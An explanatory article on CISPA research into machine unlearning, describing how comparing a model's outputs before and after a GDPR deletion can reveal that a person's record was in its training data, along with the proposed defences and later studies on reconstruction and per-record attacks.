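# CISPA research on machine unlearning and the privacy risks it creates

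## What did the CISPA researchers ask, and why could deleting data harm privacy?

Machine unlearning is the removal of a training record, and of that record's influence, from a trained machine-learning model. Organisations that train models on personal data need it when a person asks them to delete that data. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), four of whose six members worked at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, a German research institute, suspected that unlearning, which should protect the person who requests it, leaves "some imprint of the data" behind. Their experiments in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* showed that someone who compares the model's answers from before and after a deletion can often tell that the person's record used to be in the training data.

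### A right that reaches into trained models

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to erasure, better known as the right to be forgotten. An organisation must erase a person's data "without undue delay" if one of several grounds applies (EUR-Lex, 2016). For example, the organisation may no longer need the data for its original purpose, or the person may withdraw consent when there is no other legal ground for processing the data. The right does not apply where the organisation needs the data for freedom of expression, a legal obligation or a court case, among other exceptions.

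Article 17 covers "personal data" and does not mention models, so whether it applies to a model depends on whether the model still contains personal data after training. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection regulators, addressed that question in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). In the board's view, information about people can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, even if nobody designed the model to give that information out. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting such data out of it, through direct extraction or queries, is insignificant. Regulators have to judge this case by case. The board says membership inference, the type of attack that the CISPA group built on, may be possible "in realistic scenarios".

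In *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights*, Shrishak (2025) concludes that erasure means deleting both the data and their influence on the trained model. The EDPB commissioned this expert report but does not necessarily endorse it. The French regulator, the CNIL, also applies the right to erasure to both datasets and models, unless the model is anonymous, according to a summary by the law firm Hunton.

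In *Models in the dark*, Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) describe an open disagreement about how far an organisation must go to remove a person's data from a model. Some legal scholars argue that the person can demand that the organisation retrain the whole model, because no other method has a proven guarantee. The CNIL accepts that the cost of retraining may justify a refusal.

Chen and colleagues assumed in 2020 that the right covers models. The regulators' later reasoning mostly supports this assumption, though the law could still change. The member states agreed a position in October 2026 on simplifying the EU's data protection rules, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that they want to keep the GDPR's present definition of personal data, on which the whole argument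 about models depends. Negotiations on the final text are still to come.

### Classifiers, posteriors and overfitting

The models in the 2021 paper are classifiers, which sort each input into one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a classifier might take a photograph and pick one of ten labels, such as "ship" or "frog". It usually also returns a posterior, a list of probabilities with one entry per class. With three classes, a posterior might be 0.80, 0.15, 0.05. The entries sum to 1, and the largest marks the predicted class. The CISPA attack needs only black-box access, which means the attacker can send inputs to a model and read the posteriors but cannot see the model's parameters.

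A training algorithm compares the model's posterior for an example with the known correct label, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. If training goes too far, the model fits quirks of the training examples that do not recur in other data. Overfitting is the resulting gap between the model's accuracy on its training data and on new data.

The models that Chen and colleagues attacked differ widely in this respect. Their DenseNet, a large image-recognition network, classified 94.2% of its training photographs correctly but only 47.7% of new ones, a gap of 46.5 percentage points. A decision tree, which makes predictions through a branching series of simple tests, predicted people's income bracket with 85.3% accuracy on training data and 83.4% on new data, a small enough gap to show that it generalises well.

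### Taking one record out of a model

Deleting a record from the training data does not change a model that has already been trained. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) explains why the owner also can't simply subtract the record's effect from the parameters. Each adjustment during training builds on all the earlier ones, so a record used early affects every later adjustment, and nobody has an efficient way to measure what a single record contributed. The algorithm also draws examples in random order, so two runs on the same data can end with different parameters.

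The obvious remedy is for the owner to remove the record, discard the original model and train a new one from scratch on the remaining data. This works well for small models, but retraining a large one takes a lot of computation and has to be repeated for the next deletion request.

Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced, and Aggregated training) to reduce the computation that retraining takes. Suppose a company splits 1,000 customer records at random into five shards of 200 and trains a separate model on each. To classify a new input, it runs the input through all five models and averages the class probabilities they output. If a customer whose record is in the third shard asks for deletion, the company retrains the third model on the remaining 199 records and leaves the other four alone, because they were not trained on the deleted record. Say the five models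 gave some class the probabilities 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7 before the deletion, for an average of 0.70. If the retrained third model now gives 0.6, its output has dropped by 0.30, but the average, which is all that outsiders see, has dropped by only 0.06, to 0.64.

The "sliced" part of the name refers to another way the method saves time. The owner trains each shard's model on one slice of data after another and stores the parameters before adding each new slice, so retraining can restart from the last stored state that predates the deleted record. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues handled eight deletions from a dataset of purchases 4.63 times faster than by retraining from scratch, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. The method did worse on harder tasks. On ImageNet, a large image collection, it was only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy fell by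 19.45 points (counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's top five). Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced that loss to about two points.

Researchers divide unlearning methods into exact and approximate ones. Exact unlearning produces a model equivalent to one trained without the record. Because training involves chance, Bourtoule and colleagues define this to mean that the models that could result from training with a record and then unlearning it must follow the same distribution as if the owner had never used the record. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model, for instance by a short round of extra training or by undoing stored parameter updates, until the record's estimated influence is small. This takes less computation, but Shrishak points out that it lacks strong guarantees and that the usual tests of success are unreliable.

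The 2021 paper lists SISA under "approximate" algorithms, but *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022), *ERASER* (2023) and Shrishak all class it as exact. The later usage fits the definition better because a SISA system after a deletion is what SISA would have produced without the record, even though it differs from a single large model trained on all the data at once.

Exact unlearning does not guarantee privacy, however, because exactness is a property of the unlearned model alone. An owner can retrain flawlessly, so that the new model holds no trace of the record, and still have no control over what outsiders learned from the original model before it was withdrawn. Grasshoff and colleagues therefore list both exact and approximate methods among those that can expose people.

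### Guessing who was in the training data

The CISPA attack extends membership inference, an older attack that *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced for machine learning. In the classical form, an attacker who already has a person's record uses the outputs of one model to try to work out whether that record was in its training data.

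Finding out that someone's record was used to train a model can reveal something sensitive about them, even to a person who already has the record. Shokri and colleagues give an example from medicine. Suppose a hospital trains a model on the clinical records of patients with a particular disease, perhaps to work out the right dose of a drug. Anyone who discovers that a certain patient's record was in the training data learns that the patient has the disease, even if the record doesn't mention it.

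Shokri and colleagues first train "shadow models", which imitate the target model, on similar data they chose themselves, so they know which records each shadow model trained on. They collect the shadow models' posteriors for records inside and outside the training data, and use these to train a second classifier that sorts posteriors into "in" and "out". Finally, they query the target model with the person's record and give the resulting posterior to this classifier. The attack's median accuracy was 94% against models they trained through Google's commercial service and 74% against models they trained through Amazon's, using 10,000 retail records in each case. Random guessing would give 50%. On Texas hospital discharge data, the accuracy exceeded 70%.

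The attack works because many models respond differently to records they trained on. An overfitted model fits its training examples so closely that it tends to return very confident posteriors for them and less confident ones for other records. A model that generalises well returns similar posteriors for both, so the attacker cannot use them to tell which records were in the training data.

Chen and colleagues ran classical membership inference as the baseline for their own attack. They measured success by AUC, a score for how well an attack separates two groups, on which 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The baseline scored 0.630 on the heavily overfitted DenseNet but 0.497, no better than chance, on the decision tree for income. More overfitting did not always raise the AUC much. On a dataset of location check-ins in New York, the baseline scored 0.553 on a neural network with an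 overfitting gap of 25.5 points and 0.551 on a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) with a gap of only 8.1 points.

Overfitting explains much of the risk, but not all of it. Shokri and colleagues call it "a common reason but not the only one". *ML-Leaks* (2018) also relates the attack's success to the degree of overfitting. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) makes the connection mathematically precise in many settings, and also describes a training algorithm deliberately rigged to make the model vulnerable through its structure.

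All this is fairly reassuring for the owner of a model that generalises well, but only when an attacker sees just one model. A deletion request creates a second model, which differs from the first because of the record the person wanted deleted. Chen and colleagues asked whether an attacker who sees both models can do things that an attacker who sees only one cannot.

### The authors and the work before them

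The six authors are Min Chen, Zhikun Zhang, Tianhao Wang, Michael Backes, Mathias Humbert and Yang Zhang. Chen, Backes and the two Zhangs were at CISPA. Wang had been a doctoral student at Purdue University in the United States, and Humbert was at the University of Lausanne when the first paper came out. Chen joined the group of Backes, CISPA's founding director, in August 2019, according to Theobald's (2022) article for the institute, *How machines learn to forget*.

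They posted the first paper as a preprint in May 2020 and presented it in November 2021 at CCS, one of the main conferences in computer security. The second, "Graph Unlearning", appeared as a preprint in March 2021 and at CCS in November 2022. It introduces GraphEraser, a method for removing people's data from models of social and other networks, where SISA's random split would destroy the links between people.

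Backes and Yang Zhang had compared two versions of a model before, in *Updates-Leak* (Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2019). They wrote it with three other researchers, and it appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2020. The paper is about models that their owners keep training on newly collected data. The attacker sends the same 100 inputs to the model before and after an update and subtracts one set of class probabilities from the other. With ten classes this gives 1,000 differences, which the attacker feeds into a neural network to try to work out what the new data were. When the update was a single image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the attack identified the image's class correctly 96% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing. Other versions of the attack tried to reconstruct the added records themselves, for updates of up to 100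 records.

Salem and colleagues studied an attacker who tries to recover unknown records that were added to a model's training data. In 2021, Chen and colleagues studied the removal of a record instead. Their attacker already has the record and queries both the original and unlearned models with it to determine whether it was in the original model's training data but absent from the unlearned model's.

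Chen and colleagues cite earlier examples of harm from deletion outside ordinary classifiers. One line of work showed that outsiders could rediscover web addresses that search engines had delisted, because the rules differed between regions. Another study recovered deleted members of a network from two versions of its numerical representation.

The person at risk also differs. Salem and colleagues worried mainly about the model owner, whose data and intellectual property an update might reveal. Deletion can instead expose the person who used a legal right to protect their privacy. An owner who fears an attack can delay an update, but Article 17 leaves much less room to delay a deletion.

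## How does comparing two versions of a model expose a deleted record?

When an owner retrains a model without a certain record, the model's posterior for that record tends to change more than its posteriors for records it never trained on. Chen and colleagues built the two-model attack on this tendency. The attacker compares the record's posteriors from the two versions to guess whether the owner deleted the record.

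### What the attacker has

With only black-box access, the attacker sends the target's record, such as a row of census answers, to the original model and stores the posterior. After the deletion, they send the same record to the unlearned model and get a second posterior. Chen and colleagues consider this realistic for models that companies offer as online services, because customers can query them at any time and keep the results. But nobody can query the original model once the owner has replaced it, so the attacker must have picked the target before the deletion or have routinely queried the model with a long list of people's records.

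If the two posteriors are identical, the attacker assumes that the owner deleted nothing and stops. If they differ, the owner has changed the model, but perhaps to delete someone else's record. The attacker still has to work out whether the owner deleted the target's record or never used it.

To do this, the attacker also needs a shadow dataset, a collection of similar records to practice the attack on. It doesn't have to come from the same source as the owner's data.

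### Rehearsing on shadow models

The attacker queries both models with the target's record and combines the two posteriors into one set of numbers. An attack classifier then uses these numbers to estimate how likely it is that the owner deleted the record.

The attacker trains this classifier using shadow models, as Shokri and colleagues did, but in pairs. The attacker first sets aside a fifth of the shadow dataset. They train a shadow original model on records from the rest, remove one record, and retrain to get a shadow unlearned model. Sending the removed record to both models gives a pair of posteriors that the attacker labels "deleted". The attacker repeats this with other records. They also send the shadow models the records set aside, which no shadow model trained on, to get an equal number of pairs labelled "never used". A standard classifier, such as a random forest, then learns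 to separate the two groups.

By default, Chen and colleagues trained 20 shadow original models on 5,000 records each and made 100 separate deletions from each training set, producing 2,000 retrained models. An attacker could succeed with far fewer models and records. In tests against a decision tree, the AUC rose sharply between one and five shadow original models and then levelled off. Raising the number of training records per shadow model from 500 to 1,000 increased the AUC of one version of the attack from 0.67 to 0.83, but adding more records didn't help. The number of deletions per model had little effect.

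### Five ways to combine two posteriors

In an invented example with three classes, the original model's posterior for a deleted record is (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), and the unlearned model's is (0.55, 0.30, 0.15). The attacker can join the two lists into a single list of six numbers, which Chen and colleagues call direct concatenation. They can also subtract the second list from the first, which gives the direct difference, (0.15, −0.10, −0.05). Or they can reduce the change to one number, the Euclidean distance, by squaring the three differences, adding them and taking the square root, which gives √0.035, or about 0.19.

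Suppose another record, which was never in the data, moves from (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) to (0.59, 0.31, 0.10), a distance of only about 0.01. An attacker who saw just the original model would have top probabilities of 0.70 and 0.60 to compare, which are much harder to tell apart than the distances of 0.19 and 0.01.

In the remaining two methods, sorted concatenation and sorted difference, the attacker first sorts the original posterior from largest to smallest and puts the unlearned posterior in the same class order. The first position then always corresponds to the class the original model rated most likely, whether that was "ship" or "frog", so the attack classifier can learn one pattern for all classes.

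Chen and colleagues recommend concatenation for overfitted models, differences for models that generalise well, and sorting in both cases. They compared the methods on two models, using four types of attack classifier. Against a logistic regression (a simple model that adds up weighted inputs) trained on New York check-ins, direct concatenation had an AUC between 0.485 and 0.524, about the same as guessing, while Euclidean distance reached at least 0.942 with every classifier. Against ResNet50, a heavily overfitted image-recognition network, sorted concatenation did best with three of the four classifiers. Sorting raised the AUC in 15 of 16 comparisons.

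The rule probably holds because subtracting one version's posteriors from the other's discards some of what an overfitted model's posteriors already reveal about membership. When a model generalises well, only the change between versions is useful.

### Measuring the privacy lost through deletion

Besides the AUC, Chen and colleagues wanted to know how much an attacker gains from seeing the second model, so they defined two further measures. Let b be 1 if a record was in the original training data and 0 if it was not. Let q be the confidence of classical membership inference that the record was a member, and p the confidence of the two-model attack. For n records:

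DegCount = (1/n) Σ [b × 1(p > q) + (1 − b) × 1(p < q)]

DegRate = (1/n) Σ [b × (p − q) + (1 − b) × (q − p)]

The expression 1(…) equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. DegCount, short for Degradation Count, is thus the share of records for which the two-model attack puts more confidence in the correct answer than the classical attack does. DegRate, or Degradation Rate, is the average gain in that confidence. These four invented records show the calculation:

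| Record | b | q (classical) | p (two-model) | Counts towards DegCount | Gain in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, deleted | 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | yes | 0.40 |
| B, deleted | 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | yes | 0.20 |
| C, never used | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | yes | 0.30 |
| D, never used | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | no | −0.10 |

DegCount is 3/4, or 0.75, and DegRate is 0.80/4, or 0.20. DegCount doesn't measure the size of each gain, so it has to be read alongside DegRate. A rise from 0.50 to 0.51 on a deleted record counts as much as a rise from 0.50 to 0.90. The highest values Chen and colleagues found on tabular data were 0.94 for DegCount and 0.40 for DegRate.

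### Results when the owner retrains from scratch

The experiments used seven datasets. Adult, the only one with a person's details in each record, contains census data from which a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. Accident covers traffic accidents in the United States. Insta-NY and Insta-LA contain Instagram check-ins in New York and Los Angeles. Each Instagram record describes a place and its visitor numbers by hour of the week, so the attack on this data detects the deletion of a place. MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR10 and STL10 are image collections. Insta-LA and STL10 were used only to test whether the attack transfers to new data.

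Chen and colleagues gave half of each dataset to the model owner and half to the attacker. They trained each target model on 5,000 records by default and retrained it from scratch after removing one. The table gives the AUC of both attacks, with the overfitting gap in percentage points.

| Dataset | Model attacked | Overfitting gap | Two-model attack | Classical attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Logistic regression | 1.3 | 0.600 | 0.505 |
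| Adult | Decision tree | 1.9 | 0.882 | 0.497 |
| Adult | Random forest | 0.9 | 0.659 | 0.459 |
| Adult | Multilayer perceptron | 0.4 | 0.506 | 0.503 |
| Accident | Logistic regression | 0.4 | 0.538 | 0.494 |
| Accident | Decision tree | 2.1 | 0.929 | 0.501 |
| Accident | Random forest | 2.1 | 0.780 | 0.499 |
| Accident | Multilayer perceptron | 2.6 | 0.513 | 0.493 |
| Insta-NY | Logistic regression | 6.9 | 0.983 | 0.490 |
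| Insta-NY | Decision tree | 3.1 | 0.941 | 0.503 |
| Insta-NY | Random forest | 8.1 | 0.685 | 0.551 |
| Insta-NY | Multilayer perceptron | 25.5 | 0.619 | 0.553 |
| MNIST | Small image network | 0.3 | 0.511 | 0.496 |
| CIFAR10 | DenseNet | 46.5 | 0.881 | 0.630 |
| CIFAR10 | ResNet50 | 38.3 | 0.719 | 0.548 |

An AUC of 0.882 means that the attack ranks a deleted record above a never-used one about 88% of the time. An owner who ran only the classical attack on the decision tree for Adult would have concluded that the model was safe. The gap is even larger for the logistic regression on Insta-NY, where the AUC is 0.983, compared with 0.490 for the classical attack. For the DenseNet, access to the second model raised the AUC from 0.630 to 0.881.

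In four of the fifteen cases, however, the two-model attack scored below 0.54. Against the multilayer perceptron (a basic neural network) on Adult, it scored 0.506 and the classical attack scored 0.503. Chen and colleagues give no margin of error, and with 2,000 deletions per setting, a difference of 0.003 could easily be chance. On MNIST the scores were 0.511 and 0.496, so an attacker with both models would still be close to guessing. The attack also stayed near chance against the multilayer perceptron on Accident. The two-model attack scored higher than the classical attack in every case, as the paper stresses, but in these low-scoring cases the person who asked for deletion lost very little privacy.

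The attack's success depends heavily on the type of model. On the same census data, it scored 0.882 against a decision tree and 0.506 against a multilayer perceptron, though both generalise well. Chen and colleagues conclude that their attack is "relatively independent of the overfitting level". The tabular results fit that conclusion, but among the image models the heavily overfitted DenseNet leaked most and the MNIST network least, which they attribute to overfitting.

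Decision trees leaked the most overall, although a logistic regression had the highest single score. A tree sorts records into end points called leaves, and the posterior is the mix of classes among the training records in a leaf. Chen and colleagues suggest that removing one record can change the tree's structure, and with it the posterior. Even if the structure stays the same, the probabilities are very sensitive to deletion. If a leaf holds 200 people, of whom 160 are high earners, it gives a probability of 0.800. After the owner removes one high earner, 159 of the remaining 199 people are high earners, and the probability becomes 0.799. The attacker can notice this tiny change because the probabilities in all the other leaves stay the same.

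This also limits the attack. The trees had at most ten leaves, and if a record never used in training lands in the same leaf as the deleted one, both show exactly the same change and the attacker can't tell them apart. This probably explains much of the gap between the trees' scores and a perfect 1.

It is less clear why the multilayer perceptrons leaked so little, but the randomness of training may be one cause. A neural network retrained from scratch starts from new random parameters, so its posteriors shift a little for every record, and these shifts may hide the effect of one deletion. A DenseNet also starts from new random parameters, but it fits its training images so closely that leaving one out has a much larger effect on that image's posterior.

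### Harder conditions for the attacker

A real attacker may not know what type of model the owner uses or have data from the same source. Chen and colleagues trained shadow decision trees on New York check-ins and used them to attack decision trees trained on Los Angeles check-ins. The attack's AUC was 0.931, compared with 0.944 when both sets of trees were trained on New York data. When they used shadow decision trees to attack a logistic regression trained on Los Angeles data, the AUC was 0.974.

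The attack transferred less evenly between image networks. Shadow DenseNets scored 0.881 against a DenseNet and 0.847 against a ResNet50, while shadow ResNet50s scored only 0.721 and 0.719 against the same targets. The attacker's choice of shadow architecture can therefore matter more than whether it matches the target's.

The owner may also process several deletions between the attacker's two queries. The posterior then reflects all of them, and the attacker has trouble separating the target's effect from that of the other deleted records. With fewer than ten unseen versions of the model between the queries, the attack on the logistic regression still had an AUC of at least 0.84, but the AUC fell further as the number of versions grew towards 250.

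Chen and colleagues found a similar decline when the owner removed a group of records in a single retraining. The AUC for the logistic regression fell from 0.972 for one deletion to 0.842 when the group made up 0.2% of the training data (ten of 5,000 records). They tested groups of up to 5%. Deleting records in groups protects people somewhat, although the two-model attack still outperformed the classical one.

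They then had the owner delete ten records while adding ten new ones, and report an AUC of 0.940. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.842 for ten deletions without additions. They compare the 0.940 with the 0.972 for a single deletion and conclude that additions have only a slight effect. The two experiments don't support that conclusion very well, since new records should, if anything, make a deletion harder to detect. Chen and colleagues published code with separate runs for group deletion and for simultaneous additions, so others can check the discrepancy.

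SISA weakened the attack. With five shards on Insta-NY, the AUC dropped for the models tested, and no score in the paper's chart is much above 0.8. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to averaging across shards and consider it another reason to use SISA. They tested the same attack on GraphEraser, their later method for networks, which also uses shards.

Deleting one person's record might also expose people who didn't request deletion. To test this, Chen and colleagues used the two models to look for retained records, again on Insta-NY. The attack did better than classical membership inference on the original model, but its AUC stayed below 0.6 for every type of model. Retained records are in the training data both before and after the deletion, so their posteriors change little. The experiment covered only one deletion, so it doesn't show how much an attacker could learn about retained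 records by following a model through many deletions.

### How many people ask for deletion at once?

Deleting records in a group makes each one harder to detect, so the privacy risk in practice depends partly on how many deletions a model's owner processes together. Chen and colleagues tested group deletions only up to 5% because they thought it unlikely that more users would withdraw their data, and they suggested that even 0.2% might be too high. They cited the 3.2 million requests Google had received in five years to remove web addresses from its search results, which is surely less than 0.2% of the addresses it indexes.

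This is a poor comparison. The figure comes from *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues, 2019), which counted the web addresses that about 503,000 people and organisations asked Google to hide from searches for a name. These requests concern search results, not training data. The number of pages on the web is also the wrong total to divide by, because the attack depends on the share of one model's training records that the owner removes at once. The requests also arrived unevenly, covering roughly 282,000 addresses in the first two months but an average of about 47,000 a month from January 2015.

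A scare can push deletions well past 5%. After the genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, 1.9 million of its 15 million customers, or nearly 13%, chose to delete their data, according to The Record's *23andMe leadership grilled by lawmakers demanding answers about data security*.

Laws can also bundle requests. California now lets residents send one deletion request to more than 600 data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) explains that brokers have had to download these requests since August 2026 and delete matching records on a rolling 45-day basis. More than 500,000 people had registered by late August, according to MLex's *Over 500,000 Californians seek to delete personal information from data brokers* (2026). That is a little over 1% of the state's population, though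 the share in any one broker's data will differ. The rules concern stored records, and a broker might delete those without retraining its models.

Most organisations receive few deletion requests. For the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), regulators surveyed 764 organisations, more than half of them public bodies. Most had received no erasure request in the previous two years, and about 70% received fewer than ten a year. Even among California's data brokers, about a quarter reported no deletion requests in their latest disclosures, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* (2026). So Chen and colleagues were probably right that small batches are normal, even though their evidence doesn't show it. A person is easiest to detect when nobody else asks for deletion that month.

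The 0.2% figure may not apply to models trained on more data. The target models in these experiments had 5,000 training records by default, so 0.2% meant ten people. For a model trained on a million records, it would mean 2,000. Chen and colleagues did not vary the size of the target's training data, so their results don't show whether a person's protection depends on the share of records deleted or on the number of other people deleted at the same time.

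## Do the proposed defences work, and what have later studies found?

Chen and colleagues tested four defences against the two-model attack. Publishing fewer probabilities barely helped. The attack's AUC fell sharply when the model's owner returned only the predicted class, flattened the predicted probabilities or added noise during training, at least on the few simple models they tested.

### How the four defences work

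A model owner can publish only the largest probabilities (the top-k confidences). The attacker then splits the missing probability evenly among the other classes. The New York check-ins have nine classes, so if the owner reveals only a top probability of 0.60, the attacker gives each of the other eight classes 0.05. A deletion usually shifts the top probability too, so this barely weakens the attack. On the Adult census data, which has two classes, the defence hides nothing, because the second probability is always one minus the first.

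The owner can also withhold all the probabilities and return only the predicted label, which the attacker encodes as 1 for that class and 0 for the others. Removing one record rarely changes the predicted label, so the attacker usually sees the same output before and after the deletion.

In temperature scaling, the model's owner divides the logits by a number called the temperature. Logits are the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 normally give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, but with a temperature of 2 they give about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. These flatter probabilities change less when a single record is deleted.

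Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the model. Chen and colleagues trained both the original and the unlearned model with DP-SGD, which adds random noise to each parameter update. A number called epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the guarantee. Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any training outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance, here 1 in 100,000. The factor e^ε is about 2 when ε is 0.7 and about 104 when ε is 4.64.

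The table gives the AUC against a logistic regression trained on the New York check-ins. Each column is a different type of attack classifier.

| Defence | Random forest | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.976 | 0.972 | 0.969 | 0.970 |
| Top 3 probabilities | 0.965 | 0.961 | 0.962 | 0.966 |
| Top probability only | 0.947 | 0.946 | 0.948 | 0.948 |
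| Label only | 0.546 | 0.546 | 0.546 | 0.453 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.635 | 0.654 | 0.610 | 0.653 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 4.64 | 0.519 | 0.524 | 0.519 | 0.506 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 0.7 | 0.477 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.504 |

Temperature scaling is probably weaker than it appears from these numbers. An attacker who knows the temperature can undo it by raising each probability to that power and rescaling the results to sum to 1. In the example above, squaring 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 and rescaling recovers roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Chen and colleagues did not test an attacker who does this.

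The CISPA researchers do warn that attackers could get around the label-only defence. Others had shown that an attacker can largely recover posteriors from labels, for instance by sending many slightly altered copies of a record and counting how often each label comes back. The two-model attack would then work again, but the CISPA researchers left testing this for later.

The experiments were also narrow. Label-only output worked on decision trees as well, with AUCs between 0.493 and 0.506, but Chen and colleagues tried temperature scaling and differential privacy only on logistic regression. Neither suits decision trees, which leaked most overall, because temperature scaling needs logits, which trees don't have, and DP-SGD needs a model that learns by gradual adjustment. They tested no defence on the overfitted image networks. They note that differential privacy reduces a model's accuracy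 but do not report by how much.

### What protection costs in an image network

Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) measured that drawback in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*. Their attack also compares the original and unlearned models, but it sorts records into three groups: deleted, retained and never used. With groups of equal size, random guessing would be right 33% of the time. The table shows how the defences performed on a small image network that the owner retrains from scratch. CINIC-10 is a larger collection of images similar to CIFAR-10.

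| Defence | CIFAR-10: records sorted correctly | CIFAR-10: model accuracy | CINIC-10: records sorted correctly | CINIC-10: model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 68.0% | 77.2% | 55.6% |
| Label only | 53.3% | 68.0% | 62.5% | 55.6% |
| Dropout | 43.9% | 63.2% | 58.4% | 54.9% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 5 | 34.6% | 49.8% | 35.1% | 46.8% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 2 | 33.7% | 47.0% | 34.9% | 40.1% |

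Differential privacy made the attack little better than guessing, but it lowered the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 18 to 21 percentage points. Fu and colleagues consider dropout the best trade-off between privacy and accuracy. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step (here 95% of those in the fully connected layers) so that the network memorises less. On CINIC-10, however, it was only slightly better than label-only output, and the attack still sorted well over half of the records correctly.

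Label-only output protected people much less in Fu and colleagues' experiments than in the 2021 ones. One likely reason is that Fu and colleagues let the attacker check each prediction against the record's correct label. Their network classified every training image correctly but only 56% of new images on CINIC-10, so if the original model gets an image right and the unlearned model gets it wrong, the owner has probably deleted it. The attacker in 2021 didn't use the correct label and faced models that overfitted much less. The size of the leak is uncertain because Fu and colleagues report 62.5% in one table and 69.2% in another for what appears to be the same test.

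### Recovering the deleted record itself

The attacker in the 2021 paper already has the person's record and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. In *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024), Bertran, Tang and colleagues showed that an attacker who doesn't have the record can sometimes reconstruct it from the change in the model.

Their clearest case is linear regression, which predicts a number such as income by multiplying each feature of a record by a parameter and adding up the results. Let x be the list of features in the deleted record and y its true value. Let β⁺ be the parameters of the original model and β⁻ those of the unlearned one. Training chooses the parameters with the smallest squared errors, plus a penalty on large parameters, which means that they satisfy these equations:

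C β⁺ = b

(C − x xᵀ) β⁻ = b − y x

The matrix C summarises how the features vary together in the original training data, and b summarises how they vary with the value to be predicted. Deleting the record subtracts its contribution from both. Taking the second equation from the first and rearranging gives:

C (β⁺ − β⁻) = (y − xᵀβ⁻) x

The bracket on the right is a single number, the unlearned model's error on the deleted record. The left-hand side is therefore the record's list of features multiplied by one unknown number. Most models include a constant feature that equals 1 for everybody, so its entry on the left-hand side equals the unknown number. Suppose the calculation yields (12.0, 3.6, 0.3) for age, years of schooling and the constant. Dividing by 0.3 gives (40, 12, 1), so the deleted person was 40 and had 12 years of schooling.

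The attacker needs the parameters of both models but not the training data, and can estimate C from public records of similar people. Using income data from a US census survey in three states, Bertran and colleagues reconstructed deleted records almost perfectly, even though the owner had fully retrained the model each time. A strong classical membership inference attack on linear models for the same survey tasks did little better than guessing. Here too, a model that looked safe on its own became risky once a deletion produced another version.

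The equation holds only approximately for other simple models, but the attack still recovered recognisable images from classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and on pictures of digits and clothes.

The attack needs the model's parameters, which restricts its use against most models because online services usually return only predictions. This matters less for plain linear regression, because anyone who receives exact predictions can solve for the parameters with one more query than there are features. Deleting several records together gives better protection, because the same algebra then produces a weighted sum of all the deleted records, which is much harder to separate into individual records. Bertran and colleagues deleted one record at a time and recommend differential privacy as the remedy.

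### Average scores hide the people most at risk

The 2021 attack uses the same classifier for every record. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, argue that such attacks make unlearning look safer than it is, because records differ in how easy they are to learn and to forget. For example, a model might be 90% confident about a typical photograph of a dog whether or not the photograph was in its training data, but the same confidence about a blurred, unusual one could mean the model had memorised it.

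Hayes and colleagues therefore built a separate test for each image. They collected the outputs of 128 models that had unlearned the image and 128 that had never trained on it, then checked which group the target model's output fitted better. They used 10,240 unlearned models, each made to forget 200 CIFAR-10 images from one class.

Against the two best unlearning methods, the usual kind of attack was right less than 55% of the time, which looks close to safe. The tailored attack beat guessing by two to three times as much. Under every method, some deleted images became easier to identify after unlearning. The tailored attack's accuracy also stayed above 80% on PaLM 2, a language model that had to forget invented private details.

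These experiments test approximate unlearning with an attacker who sees only the unlearned model, so they don't measure how much tailoring would improve the two-model attack. They do give reason for caution about the low scores in the 2021 paper, because an attacker could reliably identify a few people even if the AUC across thousands of deletions is 0.51.

Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, looked for those people directly. They had a model unlearn the images it had memorised most strongly, together with well-protected ones. They then counted how many deleted images an attack could find while wrongly flagging no more than 1% of the images the model never used, a limit at which guessing would find 1% of the deleted images.

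Hayes and colleagues' tailored attack on SCRUB, one of the two best methods in the earlier study, found 1.13% of randomly chosen images from one class but 8.6% of the strongly memorised ones. Naderloui and colleagues' attack found 11.8%. Another method, which prunes the network, was much more resistant, at 1.4%.

Even with a detection rate of 11.8%, an attacker could not reliably search a whole population for deletions. If ten people out of 10,000 had asked for deletion, the attacker would find about one of them and wrongly flag about 100 others. The risk is greater for someone the attacker already suspects was once in the data.

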